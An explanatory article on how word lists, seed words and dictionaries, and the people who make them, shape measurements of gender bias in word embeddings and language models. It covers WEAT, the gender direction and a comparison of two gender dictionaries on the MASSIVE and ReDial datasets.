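# How context, language and the makers of word lists shape measures of gender bias in language models

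## How a word list becomes a measure of gender bias

A language model learns from large collections of human writing and absorbs habits in how people write about women and men. When those habits lead to systematic unequal treatment because of gender, researchers call it gender bias. To measure it, they need to tell a computer which words relate to men and which to women. They usually do this with a dictionary, or lexicon, which is a list of words, each with a label or score that marks it as masculine, feminine or neutral. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) reviewed 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and found that every method relied on such lists.

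Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) argue in *Transcending the "Male Code"* that a word list, or dictionary, depends on who creates it, the context it is made for, and the language, culture, local community, religion, race, sexuality and gender of the people whose data went into it. A dictionary made for job advertisements may therefore fail on commands to a voice assistant. The researchers came to this view after two published dictionaries produced opposite results for the same set of commands, and they concluded that the field needs special dictionaries and word embeddings.

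A word list can mismeasure gender bias because a word has a different meaning in context, or because the list's makers associate it with a gender and other people do not. One of those dictionaries labels "warm" as feminine, but people who talk to a voice assistant mostly use the word to ask about the weather, so the label is wrong there no matter who chose it. It is a different problem if the makers of the list hear "warm" as a feminine trait and speakers elsewhere do not. Recruiting more varied list-makers would not fix the first problem, and a dictionary built from voice commands could still record the opinions of a narrow group.

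### Three meanings of "gendered"

How much the makers matter also depends on the kind of word in the list. A gender-marked word, such as "policewoman", specifies gender as part of its meaning. Linguists call this lexical gender. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, illustrate it with the sentence "Every son loves his parents", where "son" calls for "his" even though it refers to no particular person. Endings such as "-man" and "-ess" sometimes show the gender, but *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) notes that most English words of this kind have no such marking. A program cannot infer from the spelling of "aunt" that aunts are women, which is one reason programs need lists.

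"Tough" is a gender-associated word, meaning that its definition doesn't mention gender but some people link it with men. Many dictionaries of such words draw on social psychology, which associates agentic words (for assertiveness and achievement) with stereotypes of men, and communal words (for care and cooperation) with stereotypes of women. A list-maker who labels words this way is recording a belief about society, and such beliefs differ between people and change over time.

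Grammatical gender is a way of sorting nouns into classes. French puts *table* in the feminine class, though a table is not female. According to Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, the number of classes ranges from two in French, Hindi and Latvian to several tens in some other languages, and many of these languages also assign a class to nouns for objects. The class of a noun that refers to a person often matches that person's gender, so the two are easy to confuse. On the usual view, English has no grammatical gender, though some linguists dispute this. The grammatical meaning of "gender" is older than the social one, and Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, dates the shift towards the social meaning to feminist scholarship from the mid-1970s.

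The claim that makers shape a word list's results is strongest for gender-associated words. Two English speakers with opposite politics will agree about a word marked for gender, such as "policewoman", but may well disagree about an associated word, such as "tough". Even marked words can lose their marking in use, as "guys" does when someone says it to a mixed group. The lists mix both kinds of word. The dictionary that Roberts and Utych published in 2019 to study gendered language and partisanship contains "man", "guy" and "woman" alongside "cute", "captain" and "terrorist". So when two dictionaries give different results for the same text, part of the reason may be that one contains more marked words, and cultural differences may explain little.

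### Counting words

The simplest measure is a count of the words in a text that appear in the dictionary. A program splits the text into words, usually removes very common ones such as "the" and "and", and looks up the rest. Most programs also match related forms, so an entry for "compete" matches "competing". Seaborn and colleagues followed roughly this procedure but kept the common words when counting pronouns, since "he" and "she" are among them.

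Suppose a job advertisement reads, "We want a confident and decisive manager who is sensitive to clients and active in building a good interpersonal team." Suppose the dictionary labels "confident", "decisive" and "active" masculine and "sensitive" and "interpersonal" feminine. Three of the sentence's 20 words are masculine (15%) and two are feminine (10%), so it leans masculine. The same sentence would have no score under a dictionary that contained only "tough", "athletic", "sincere" and "cute".

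Researchers then turn the counts into a result in different ways. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, whose 2011 study of job advertisements supplied one of the best-known dictionaries, kept the percentages of masculine and feminine words as separate scores. *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* describes a later variant by Tang and colleagues, who weighted each word by how strongly it implies gender and let masculine and feminine words cancel out. An advertisement with many strongly masculine and strongly feminine words can therefore score zero, the same as one with no gendered words.

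Researchers can also choose whether to count each different word once or count every occurrence. A text that uses ten masculine words once each and one feminine word fifty times is mostly masculine by the first count and mostly feminine by the second. When every occurrence counts, a single frequent word can decide the result, which is a problem if that word also has an everyday meaning unrelated to gender, as "kind" does in "what kind of music?" If the dictionary has more masculine entries than feminine ones, masculine words have more chances to match, so Seaborn and colleagues adjusted for the size of each list.

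A related method counts how often gender-marked words appear in the same sentence as words of interest, such as occupations. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, used this method and acknowledged that it introduces noise. For example, it counts "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor, although the sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

### Comparing word embeddings

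A deeper weakness of counts is that writers mention what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse". Counting neighbouring words would therefore make nursing look like a male occupation.

Word embeddings partly avoid this problem. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often about 300 of them, which a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male" despite frequent mentions of male nurses, because the word's other contexts also affect its numbers.

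To compare two words, researchers treat each list of numbers as an arrow (a vector) and take the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For vectors $x$ and $y$ the formula is:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, as for words from unrelated contexts. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used cosines directly. For words such as "person", they averaged the cosines with a list of words for women, did the same for a list of words for men, and compared the two averages.

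The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) extends this idea to whole sets of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan presented it in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair up concepts. WEAT needs four lists. Two hold the target words $X$ and $Y$, for example words for careers and words for family. The other two, $A$ and $B$, hold attribute words, for example male and female terms. Lists that define a concept in this way are called seed words. The association of a single word $w$ is the difference between its two average cosines:

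$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive value means that $w$ lies closer to the male terms. The test statistic, $T$, adds up these values over one set of targets and subtracts the sum over the other. If each set has $m$ words, $x_1$ to $x_m$ and $y_1$ to $y_m$, it is:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[s(x_i,A,B)-s(y_i,A,B)\bigr]$$

For the effect size, which is the number most papers quote, averages replace the sums, and the spread of the values over all target words divides the difference:

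$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the same work, notes that the effect size cannot exceed 2. To get a p-value, the program splits the target words into two sets of equal size in every possible way and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Unlike in most psychology studies, the "subjects" of this test are words, so a small p-value does not show how widely people share an association.

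Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, partly to avoid being accused of picking words to suit the result. Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. But the male terms varied between tests because the original psychologists had chosen different words. They included "man" and "boy" in the test of mathematics against arts, and "uncle" and "grandfather" in the test of science against arts.

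Word lists can still pick up real gender differences. A variant of the method used eight male and eight female terms to score 50 occupation words, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. But the terms were English and the labour statistics American, so the result does not show how well the same terms, or translations of them, would work elsewhere. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) also stresses that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in a model but cannot prove that it is absent.

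### A small example

The following cosines are invented. The career words are "salary" and "office", and the family words are "home" and "wedding".

| | he | man | she | woman | father | businesswoman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| office | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| home | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| wedding | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

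The first calculation uses "he" and "man" as the male seeds and "she" and "woman" as the female seeds. The average similarity of "salary" is 0.28 to the male seeds and 0.20 to the female seeds, so its association is +0.08. The same calculation gives +0.04 for "office", −0.04 for "home" and −0.08 for "wedding". The test statistic is the sum for the career words minus the sum for the family words, or 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.24. The effect size is the gap between the career average (0.06) and the family average (−0.06), divided by the standard deviation of the four values (about 0.063), which gives about 1.90. By this measure, the embedding very strongly links men with careers and women with family.

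Replacing "man" with "father" and "woman" with "businesswoman" changes the associations to −0.02 for "salary", −0.05 for "office", +0.06 for "home" and 0 for "wedding". The test statistic becomes −0.13 and the effect size about −1.62, so the same embedding now appears to link women with careers and men with family.

Both new seeds are unambiguously gendered, but "father" is also associated with families and "businesswoman" with work, and the formula cannot separate those associations from gender. The gap between the two averages shrank by almost half (from 0.12 to 0.065, ignoring the sign), but the effect size still looks large because the spread shrank too.

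The example is contrived. With only two seeds on each side, any one word can change the score a great deal, and it would matter less in a longer list. Four target words can also be divided into two pairs in only six ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than one in six. With eight targets on each side, as in the career test, there are 12,870 ways. Antoniak and Mimno found that real scores also vary with the seeds, but only experiments can show by how much.

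### The gender direction

A year before WEAT appeared in its final form, Bolukbasi and colleagues took a different approach, based on the idea that an embedding might contain a single direction from "male" to "female". In principle, subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" would be enough to find it. But single pairs are noisy because words can have other uses. "Man" can also be a verb ("man the station") or an exclamation, and people "grandfather" a regulation, but "grandmother" has no matching verb use.

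They therefore used ten pairs, among them she–he, woman–man, daughter–son, gal–guy and Mary–John. They computed the difference for each pair and then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and they took it as the gender direction, $g$. The cosine between a word and $g$ then shows how far the word leans towards one gender. To score a whole embedding, they averaged over a list $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

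$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^{c}$$

The number $c$ sets how strict the measure is. For 327 occupations and $c=1$, the score was 0.08. The formula depends on human judgement, because people choose the pairs that define $g$ and decide which words ought to be neutral. It also ignores whether each word leans male or female, so it measures how strongly the occupations are associated with gender but not which gender they lean towards.

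The researchers recruited only workers based in the United States, partly to keep the group homogeneous and partly because "analogies, stereotypes, and biases are heavily influenced by culture". They had therefore partly anticipated the claim that Seaborn and colleagues made in 2023. They asked the workers to suggest words that are gendered by definition, then tested how accurately they could sort these words using different word pairs. Using she–he, they sorted 92% correctly, but using Mary–John, only 75%.

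The method is still in use. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) builds its gender axis from word pairs, and its main estimate was nearly the same with five pairs (−0.194) as with ten (−0.208). Changing the word list therefore does not always shift the result as much as it did in the invented example.

### Where lists enter tests of chat models

Chat models such as Claude and Gemini write whole answers, so researchers can examine that text directly. The most familiar way to use a word list here is to count how often its words appear. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) counts with a lexicon of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms, mostly gender-marked words such as "uncle" and "duke". *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) relies more on gender-associated words. It had models write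 messages for male and female audiences and scored them with nine categories of words. In the GPT-4o messages, the odds of agentic words were about four times as high for men as for women. That figure depends on which words count as agentic, which is more open to dispute than whether "uncle" is masculine. Researchers also count words in the data used to train chat models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) does this for one dataset, using a list that includes "aunt" and "queen", and finds female nouns and pronouns more often than male ones.

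Word lists also determine which questions a test includes. Many tests use a template, a sentence with gaps for a gender and an occupation, and fill the gaps from prepared lists. A template test can only find bias in the occupations that someone put on the list. If the list leaves out farm work or street trading, the test cannot show how a model treats people who do those jobs.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) asks models to rate a newly hired candidate on 100 statements from a personality questionnaire, in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, and changes only the candidate's sex. The result is the difference between the two sets of ratings, so the statements don't need to be labeled masculine or feminine. However, the test can only detect differences in the traits that the questionnaire covers.

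*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) relies on labelling phrases as feminine or masculine. It gave ten models 40 phrases, most of them stereotypically one or the other, and recorded how often each model attributed a phrase to the opposite gender. Mistral Small 4 did this more often with masculine phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did it more often with feminine ones, and Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine phrase to a woman. The choice of list can skew a measurement, but it cannot explain the differences between these models, because every model was given the same phrases.

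Some researchers look inside models instead, and they need reference words to know what to look for. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses 21 words for each gender. The male list has both "him" and "his" where the female list has only "her", and the female list includes "pregnant", which has no male counterpart. To check that the results did not depend on the choice of words, the researchers repeated the analysis with a list of family roles and pronouns, and again with first names alone.

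Language models can now make the word lists too. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 to generate the gendered words, then compares their lists with an existing one that people have checked.

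## Who makes the lists and from what sources

People wrote most of the word lists in use today, often leaving little record of why they chose one word over another. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words from the 18 papers in their survey and tried to trace the source of each set. The sources they could identify fell into seven types. Some papers used several types, so the counts below add up to more than 18.

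| Source of the words | Papers | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a collection of texts | 7 | Identity terms that are frequent in Wikipedia | Unsuitable words slip in unless someone checks the output |
| Reused from earlier research on bias | 7 | The lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues | A word may be rarer, or mean something else, in the new texts |
| Borrowed from the social sciences | 6 | Words from the Implicit Association Test | Researchers trust the original study and skip their own checks |
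| Chosen by hand | 5 | Identity terms picked for a study of Twitter | The list depends on the researchers noticing their own biases |
| Adapted from existing lexicons and word databases | 3 | Lists of positive and negative words | Earlier checks may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Collected from crowd workers | 2 | Ratings of items by gender, race and class | It is hard to control who takes part, and popular stereotypes get in |
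| Taken from population data | 2 | Names from the US census | The data are mostly American and reduce groups to simple categories |

Reuse matters more than its frequency alone would lead one to expect, because a copied list keeps the risks of the original. Researchers most often copied lists from Bolukbasi and colleagues and from Caliskan and colleagues. Bolukbasi and colleagues recruited only US-based workers, so anyone who applies their list to British newspapers or Indian film scripts is relying on American judgements, perhaps without knowing it. Reuse does let researchers try out the same words on many different texts, but Antoniak and Mimno found that people often adopted a list simply because someone had already published it.

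Population data can also produce bad word lists, even though they seem more objective than a researcher's intuition. A 2018 study by Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames to represent Black Americans and 20 to represent white Americans, but 19 of the names are on both lists. First names overlap less between genders, but using them still assumes that a name reveals a person's gender. It also assumes that American naming habits apply to the texts being studied, even though a collection such as Wikipedia has many writers from other countries.

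### Stereotypes inside the lists

Some lists contain the stereotypes that researchers want to measure. In 2016 Fast and colleagues published a set of word categories for analysing text, which crowd workers had helped to check. Their category for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum" alongside "laundry" and "vacuum", but no word for a father. If a researcher uses this category to test whether novels associate women with housework, every "mom" will count as housework, so the association will appear even in a novel whose mothers do no housework.

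The category for ugliness in the same collection includes "fat", "chubby", "obese" and "wrinkled". A text about older or heavier people will therefore score as being about ugliness, and if it mentions more women than men, women will seem to be described as ugly. Antoniak and Mimno accept that a researcher may include such words on purpose, for example to study prejudice against fat people, but they object to including them without noticing.

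A word can also distort a measure of bias without being a stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues' list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which nearly everyone would agree is unpleasant. But in health journalism the word may appear near "women" only because the article is about breast cancer.

Lists of gender-marked words are safer but still have problems. For example, a list by Zhao and colleagues (2018) has "spinster" on the female side and "bachelor" on the male side. The two words differ in more than gender, since "spinster" is often an insult and "bachelor" usually isn't.

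### How researchers built three well-known resources

In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011), Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, three psychologists working in Canada and the United States, wanted to explain why so few women work in fields such as engineering. American newspapers had stopped printing separate job columns for men and women by 1973, and employers no longer openly advertised for men. The psychologists suspected that the wording of advertisements still suggested a preference for men. They therefore needed a list of words that fit stereotypes of men, such as "leader", "competitive" and "dominant", and another of words that fit stereotypes of women, such as "support", "understand" and "interpersonal".

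Gaucher and colleagues compiled their own word lists from traits that earlier psychologists had published, including Sandra Bem's 1974 list, so some of the labels in their 2011 dictionary come from judgements almost four decades older. They support the idea of gendered wording by citing research on what people believe about women and men and research on how women and men talk. Beliefs and speech can differ, because people may expect women to be supportive whether or not women use the word "support" more often.

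The labels make most sense in job advertisements, the setting they were made for, where such words describe the company or its ideal employee. In the paper's examples, a company in a male-dominated field might boast of its "dominance" of the market where another would mention its "excellence", and one employer might want someone to "analyze" markets where another asks for "understanding". In other texts, "support" might refer to a roof beam or a helpline. Gaucher and colleagues then coded more than 4,000 advertisements and ran experiments in which participants read specially written ones, but they did not offer the list as a measure of gender in English generally.

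Donald Trump's presidency had drawn attention to masculine rhetoric, and Roberts and Utych wanted to test whether Republican and Democratic politicians use gendered language differently. For *Linking Gender, Language, and Partisanship* (2020, first published in 2019), they had people rate how masculine or feminine 700 words are. *A Delicate Hand or Two-Fisted Aggression*, a later study that uses the resulting dictionary, contrasts this approach with work that assumes whole classes of words are gendered, citing Gaucher and colleagues as an example.

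Ratings have an advantage over assumptions because they can show disagreement. *Data from Gendered Language Dictionary Developed by Roberts and Utych (2019)*, part of the genCountR package for the programming language R, gives each word's average rating and its standard deviation, which measures how much the raters differed. A plain list doesn't distinguish words the raters agreed on from words that divided them. But before a program can count masculine words, someone has to decide how high a word's average rating must be for it to qualify. A strict cut-off might keep little more than words like "man", while a loose one would add words that the raters considered only slightly masculine.

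The ratings also depend on who gives them. Roberts and Utych found that Republican men were the most likely to rate words as more masculine. A sample with more of them would have produced a more masculine dictionary from the same words. This is more direct evidence that makers shape a list than anything in the list's documented origins, because it links a social group to the ratings.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a more balanced group of raters. *Semantic gender* (2024), a Dutch project, had 80 people each rate about 6,000 words on a five-point scale. Ten men and ten women rated every one of its 24,037 words, so neither sex dominates the average. Researchers would also have to balance the raters' politics to prevent the kind of political imbalance that matters for the American dictionary.

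Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), who worked mainly at Facebook's AI research laboratory, wanted to rely less on word lists in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*. They objected mainly that lists leave out context and don't separate the gender of the speaker, the person addressed and the person discussed. Without context, a list can't show that "bag" can be an insult to an elderly woman, but only after "old". They also objected that all English lists contain only explicitly gendered words such as "sister". That is too strong, since the list Gaucher and colleagues published in 2011 consists of words like "leader".

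Their alternative was a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort text into categories. To test it, they asked crowd workers to write sentences whose gender was known. The workers first held conversations as invented people, then rewrote each line so that most people would guess that a man or a woman was speaking, being addressed or being talked about. They also recorded how sure they were that others would guess correctly. In all, they produced 2,345 rewritten lines.

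In one example from Dinan and colleagues' test set, a worker had to make a line sound as if a man had said it. The original speaker was a chef, and the worker changed this to "a chef and nfl player" and marked the guess as certain. Only readers who know that the NFL is the American professional football league would recognize the clue. Dinan and colleagues told workers to predict what most people would think, so the test set contains stereotypes by design. The workers still decided what "most people" think, and Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that workers might act out a gender unnaturally when it differs from their own.

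The project still used word lists. The classifier learned from eight existing datasets, and the researchers generated the gender labels for several of them automatically. They labelled Wikipedia biographies by counting pronouns, and film characters by using family words such as "daughter" together with records of American baby names. So a classifier can take context into account and still learn from labels that depend on a short list of words and one country's naming habits.

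### Published dictionaries as a source

Researchers who don't want to decide for themselves which words are gendered can rely on the people who write dictionaries. The program in *Inferring Gender* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) looks up a noun in Merriam-Webster, Dictionary.com and WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. In each source, it searches the first 20 words of the first four definitions for words from five pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "husband" and "wife". It labels the noun masculine or feminine according to which gender's words appear more often, or neutral if there is a tie. The noun's final label is the one given by a majority of the three sources.

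Merriam-Webster defines a nun as "a woman belonging to a religious order", so the program labels "nun" feminine. The program uses a separate rule for words that end in "-man" or "-woman", because WordNet defines a businessman simply as a person in business.

The program labelled 87% of a list of 134 nouns correctly, but Bartl and Leavy had used the same list to choose its settings. It labelled 84% correctly in a fairer test, a sample of 515 nouns from Wikipedia. This sample includes only nouns that the program had labelled masculine or feminine based on at least one of the three sources. The research team judged 310 of them, or 60%, to be neutral. Evidently, the definitions of many words that do not specify gender still mention men or women.

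The program's accuracy also depends heavily on which dictionary it reads. On the Wikipedia nouns, it was 82% accurate with Merriam-Webster alone, 63% with WordNet and 61% with Dictionary.com. The words and the counting rule were the same each time, so the differences come from what each source includes and how its lexicographers write.

Another version of the paper, *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, traces several mistakes to particular definitions. The program labelled "crew" masculine because WordNet's fourth definition describes a rowing crew as a "team of men". It labelled "nurse" and "soprano" feminine. Other errors come from the counting rule, as when "woman" and "husband" cancel out in WordNet's definition of "widow". A definition of "pope" may not mention that popes are men because the lexicographer assumes readers know.

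Most lexicographers now work from a corpus, a large collection of texts, and describe how the writers of those texts use a word. In *The Influence of the Corpus on the Representation of Gender Stereotypes* (2022), Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger examined how the choice of texts affects the way a dictionary portrays men and women. They had noticed that elexiko, a modern German dictionary with no examples from older editions, still described both in stereotypical ways. The dictionary, which relied on newspapers, emphasizes what men do in its entry for *Mann* (man) and what happens to women in its entry for *Frau* (woman).

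They therefore looked for the words most strongly associated with *Mann* and *Frau* in three collections of German texts. These are some of the adjectives they found, in translation:

| Texts | *Mann* | *Frau* |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | armed, masked, unemployed, powerful | pregnant, employed, raped |
| Fiction | gaunt, stocky, bearded | blond, pretty, married, divorced |
| Magazines | attractive, married, naked, gay | self-confident, independent, emancipated, attractive |

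The newspapers describe men as violent because they report violence. A lexicographer working from the magazines would instead have found women described as confident and men as attractive. But the fiction goes back to 1893 and the magazines only to 2005, so some of the difference between them may reflect changing times rather than the kind of text.

Lexicographers disagree about what to do with such findings. In 2019 a campaigner objected to the insulting synonyms for "woman" in Oxford University Press's dictionaries, and 30,000 people signed her petition. Oxford replied that its dictionaries "strive to reflect, rather than dictate, language". Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger respond that there is no single usage to reflect, because usage varies with the texts analysed. They suggest analysing several kinds of text separately and comparing them. In one German dictionary of word combinations, the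 editors went further and deliberately gave *Mann* and *Frau* entries with the same structure.

A researcher who measures bias with a program that looks for gender-marked words would do better with carefully edited definitions, because these would not describe a rowing crew as men. But to find out which stereotypes are common, a researcher needs the unedited usage.

The same questions arise outside English and German. Čarapić and Vuković-Stamatović (2025), in *Gender Bias in Computer-generated Thesauri*, quote a 2007 Serbian dictionary that defines a man first as a person and a woman first as a human being able to give birth. They then study Kontekst.io, a popular online thesaurus that a computer generated from word embeddings. The Serbian embeddings came from about 555 million words of text on Serbian websites. The researchers found gender bias throughout the four entries they examined,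 which were "woman", "man", "young woman" and "young man". Because no lexicographer chose the entries, they were free of a lexicographer's prejudices, but they reproduced the prejudices in the website text, and nobody was left to correct them.

### What list-makers write down

The 178 seed sets were needlessly hard to trace. Antoniak and Mimno found some only in code and others at web addresses that the papers did not mention. They never found the full list for one paper, and for several they couldn't tell which words belonged to which experiment. They recommend that researchers publish every seed word, define the concept it stands for and explain why they chose it. They also advise testing other lists for the same concept, because their own experiments showed that results can change with the words.

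Their advice builds on earlier proposals for documenting data. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a written description that accompanies a collection of language data. In it, the makers explain why they selected the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, who spoke or wrote them, and in what situation. They also describe the annotators, including details such as their age, gender and native language, and this description would matter most for a dictionary based on ratings.

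Even a short record can show readers where a word list came from and what the researchers changed. According to the supplementary material to *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, the researchers took their words for men and women from LIWC, a widely used set of word categories, and removed unsuitable ones, such as those that were too narrow.

Basic facts about annotators may not be enough, however. *Gender Bias in Text* (2022) describes its nine annotators as graduate-level students with extensive experience of gender bias. They probably notice bias that others miss, but they may also share opinions that are less common among the general public. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) measured attitudes directly with psychological questionnaires. Annotators with stronger right-wing authoritarian traits labelled more items as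 sexist, while those with more neosexist attitudes (roughly, the belief that women no longer face discrimination) labelled fewer. Both groups could easily have the same ages and nationalities. These annotators judged whole texts, so the result does not carry over directly to word lists, but it fits the difference Roberts and Utych found between Republican men and other raters.

Especially little is recorded about how tests in languages other than English were made. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers from before 2025 and examined 124 tests of social bias, including gender bias. The researchers who published the tests played a significant part in writing or adapting about 48% of them. Annotators or experts from the culture contributed to 27% and crowd workers to 17%, while 24% used language technology, for example to translate an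 English test.

Only 45 of the 124 tests (36%) came with an explicit account of the cultural questions their makers had considered. For another 65 (52%), the only sign of cultural awareness was that people from the culture had taken part, with no record of which problems they raised or how they solved them. The remaining 14 (11%) showed no attention to culture. The makers of those 65 tests may have worked carefully, but as Gamboa and colleagues point out, without a record nobody else can judge whether the questions suit the culture they are supposed to test.

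## Different dictionaries applied to the same text

If the origins of a word list affect its results, two lists with different origins should sometimes disagree about the same text. Seaborn and colleagues found such a disagreement while studying whether the data that developers use to train voice assistants contain an easily overlooked masculine bias. The bias might be in words that people associate with men, or in a habit of treating men as the default. To look for gender-associated words, they used the only two suitable dictionaries they could find: the one that Gaucher and colleagues wrote for job advertisements and the one that Roberts and Utych made for political language.

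### Voice commands and film conversations

One of the texts was the American English part of MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants that Amazon released in April 2022. MASSIVE contains about a million requests in 51 languages, which professional translators adapted from SLURP, an earlier English collection (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers made up the English requests for an imaginary household robot, and more than 100 people then read them aloud in homes and offices. The American English part has 113,979 words, and a typical request is "how do you subtract numbers". The collection grew out of only 200 prepared prompts, so a single prompt about pets, for example, could have put the same word into the data many times.

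The other text, ReDial, is twelve times as long, with 1,371,903 words in 11,348 English conversations about films. *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations* (2018), the paper that introduced it, describes how crowd workers chatted in pairs, one asking for film suggestions and the other making them. The workers marked film titles with an "@" sign, and the published conversations replace each marked title with a number. The "man" in *Iron Man* is therefore not counted if the worker marked the title. Researchers still use ReDial to test recommendation systems, as *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026) does.

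### What each dictionary found

Seaborn and colleagues ran the political dictionary in two versions. Raters had scored its words on a seven-point scale on which 4 is neutral and higher scores are more masculine. The loose version counts words that scored 5 or more as masculine and 3 or less as feminine. The strict version requires a score above 5.5 or below 2.5.

| Text | Dictionary | Masculine matches | Feminine matches | Masculine share |
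|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | Political, loose | 93 | 79 | 54.1% |
| MASSIVE | Political, strict | 9 | 3 | 75.0% |
| MASSIVE | Job advertisements | 13 | 74 | 14.9% |
| ReDial | Political, loose | 1,696 | 10,724 | 13.7% |
| ReDial | Political, strict | 989 | 831 | 54.3% |
| ReDial | Job advertisements | 91 | 4,237 | 2.1% |

The paper's summary tables swap the two totals for the job-advertisement dictionary, so MASSIVE appears to have 74 masculine matches. The running text gives the correct totals, which match the sums of the paper's counts for individual words.

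On MASSIVE, then, the political dictionary found slightly more masculine words, while the job-advertisement dictionary found almost six times as many feminine words as masculine ones. The first of these results is weak. A chi-square test shows whether two counts differ by more than chance would explain. If masculine and feminine matches are equally likely, the test value for $m$ masculine and $f$ feminine matches is:

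$$\chi^2=\frac{(m-f)^2}{m+f}$$

Chance alone produces a chi-squared value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. For 93 against 79 the value is 1.14, so the political dictionary gives no good evidence of a lean in either direction. Its result also varies within the dataset. MASSIVE has three parts, for training a model, checking it during training and testing it at the end, and the masculine share in these parts is 55%, 68% and 42%. The job-advertisement dictionary's result, with a value of about 43, is much too lopsided to be chance. The two dictionaries therefore disagree, with a clearly feminine result from the job-advertisement dictionary and a roughly even one from the political dictionary.

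Two versions of a single dictionary produced a larger gap. On ReDial, the masculine share was 13.7% with the loose version of the political dictionary and 54.3% with the strict one. The raters, their ratings and the text were the same, so neither culture nor purpose can explain it. The difference arises mostly because "love" and "hope" meet the loose standard for a feminine word but not the strict one.

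The counting method matters just as much. When Seaborn and colleagues counted each different word once, instead of every occurrence, the loose political dictionary's result for ReDial rose from 13.7% masculine to 65.8%. But about 68% of that dictionary's entries are masculine (77, against 36 feminine), so one would expect a figure near 66% if masculine and feminine entries were equally likely to appear in the text. The job-advertisement dictionary is almost balanced, with 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries, and gave 48.6% by the same method. In a long text, the result of counting each word once mostly reflects the make-up of the dictionary.

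### "Warm", "kind" and "love"

Seaborn and colleagues checked how people had used the matching words in the data. The job-advertisement dictionary lists "warm" and "kind" as feminine. "Warm" occurs 17 times in MASSIVE, almost always in questions about the weather, and "kind" nearly always means "type" in both datasets.

Four words, "quiet", "warm", "kind" and "together", account for 61 of the job-advertisement dictionary's 74 feminine matches in MASSIVE. Without them, the count would be 13 masculine and 13 feminine. That 50% share is close to the political dictionary's 54.1%, so the disagreement between the two dictionaries would almost disappear.

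The same thing happened on a larger scale in ReDial, where Seaborn and colleagues counted 1,787 masculine and 14,910 feminine matches with the two dictionaries combined. "Love" (6,462 matches), "kind" (3,801) and "hope" (3,028) made up 89% of the feminine total. People mostly used "love" to state a preference, as in "I do love scary movies." Without these three words, the masculine share of all matches would rise from 10.7% to 52.5%.

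ReDial's instructions help to explain why "kind" occurs about once in every three conversations. According to *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, the worker who wanted a film had to explain what kind of film he or she liked. The word might have been far less common in a dataset with different instructions.

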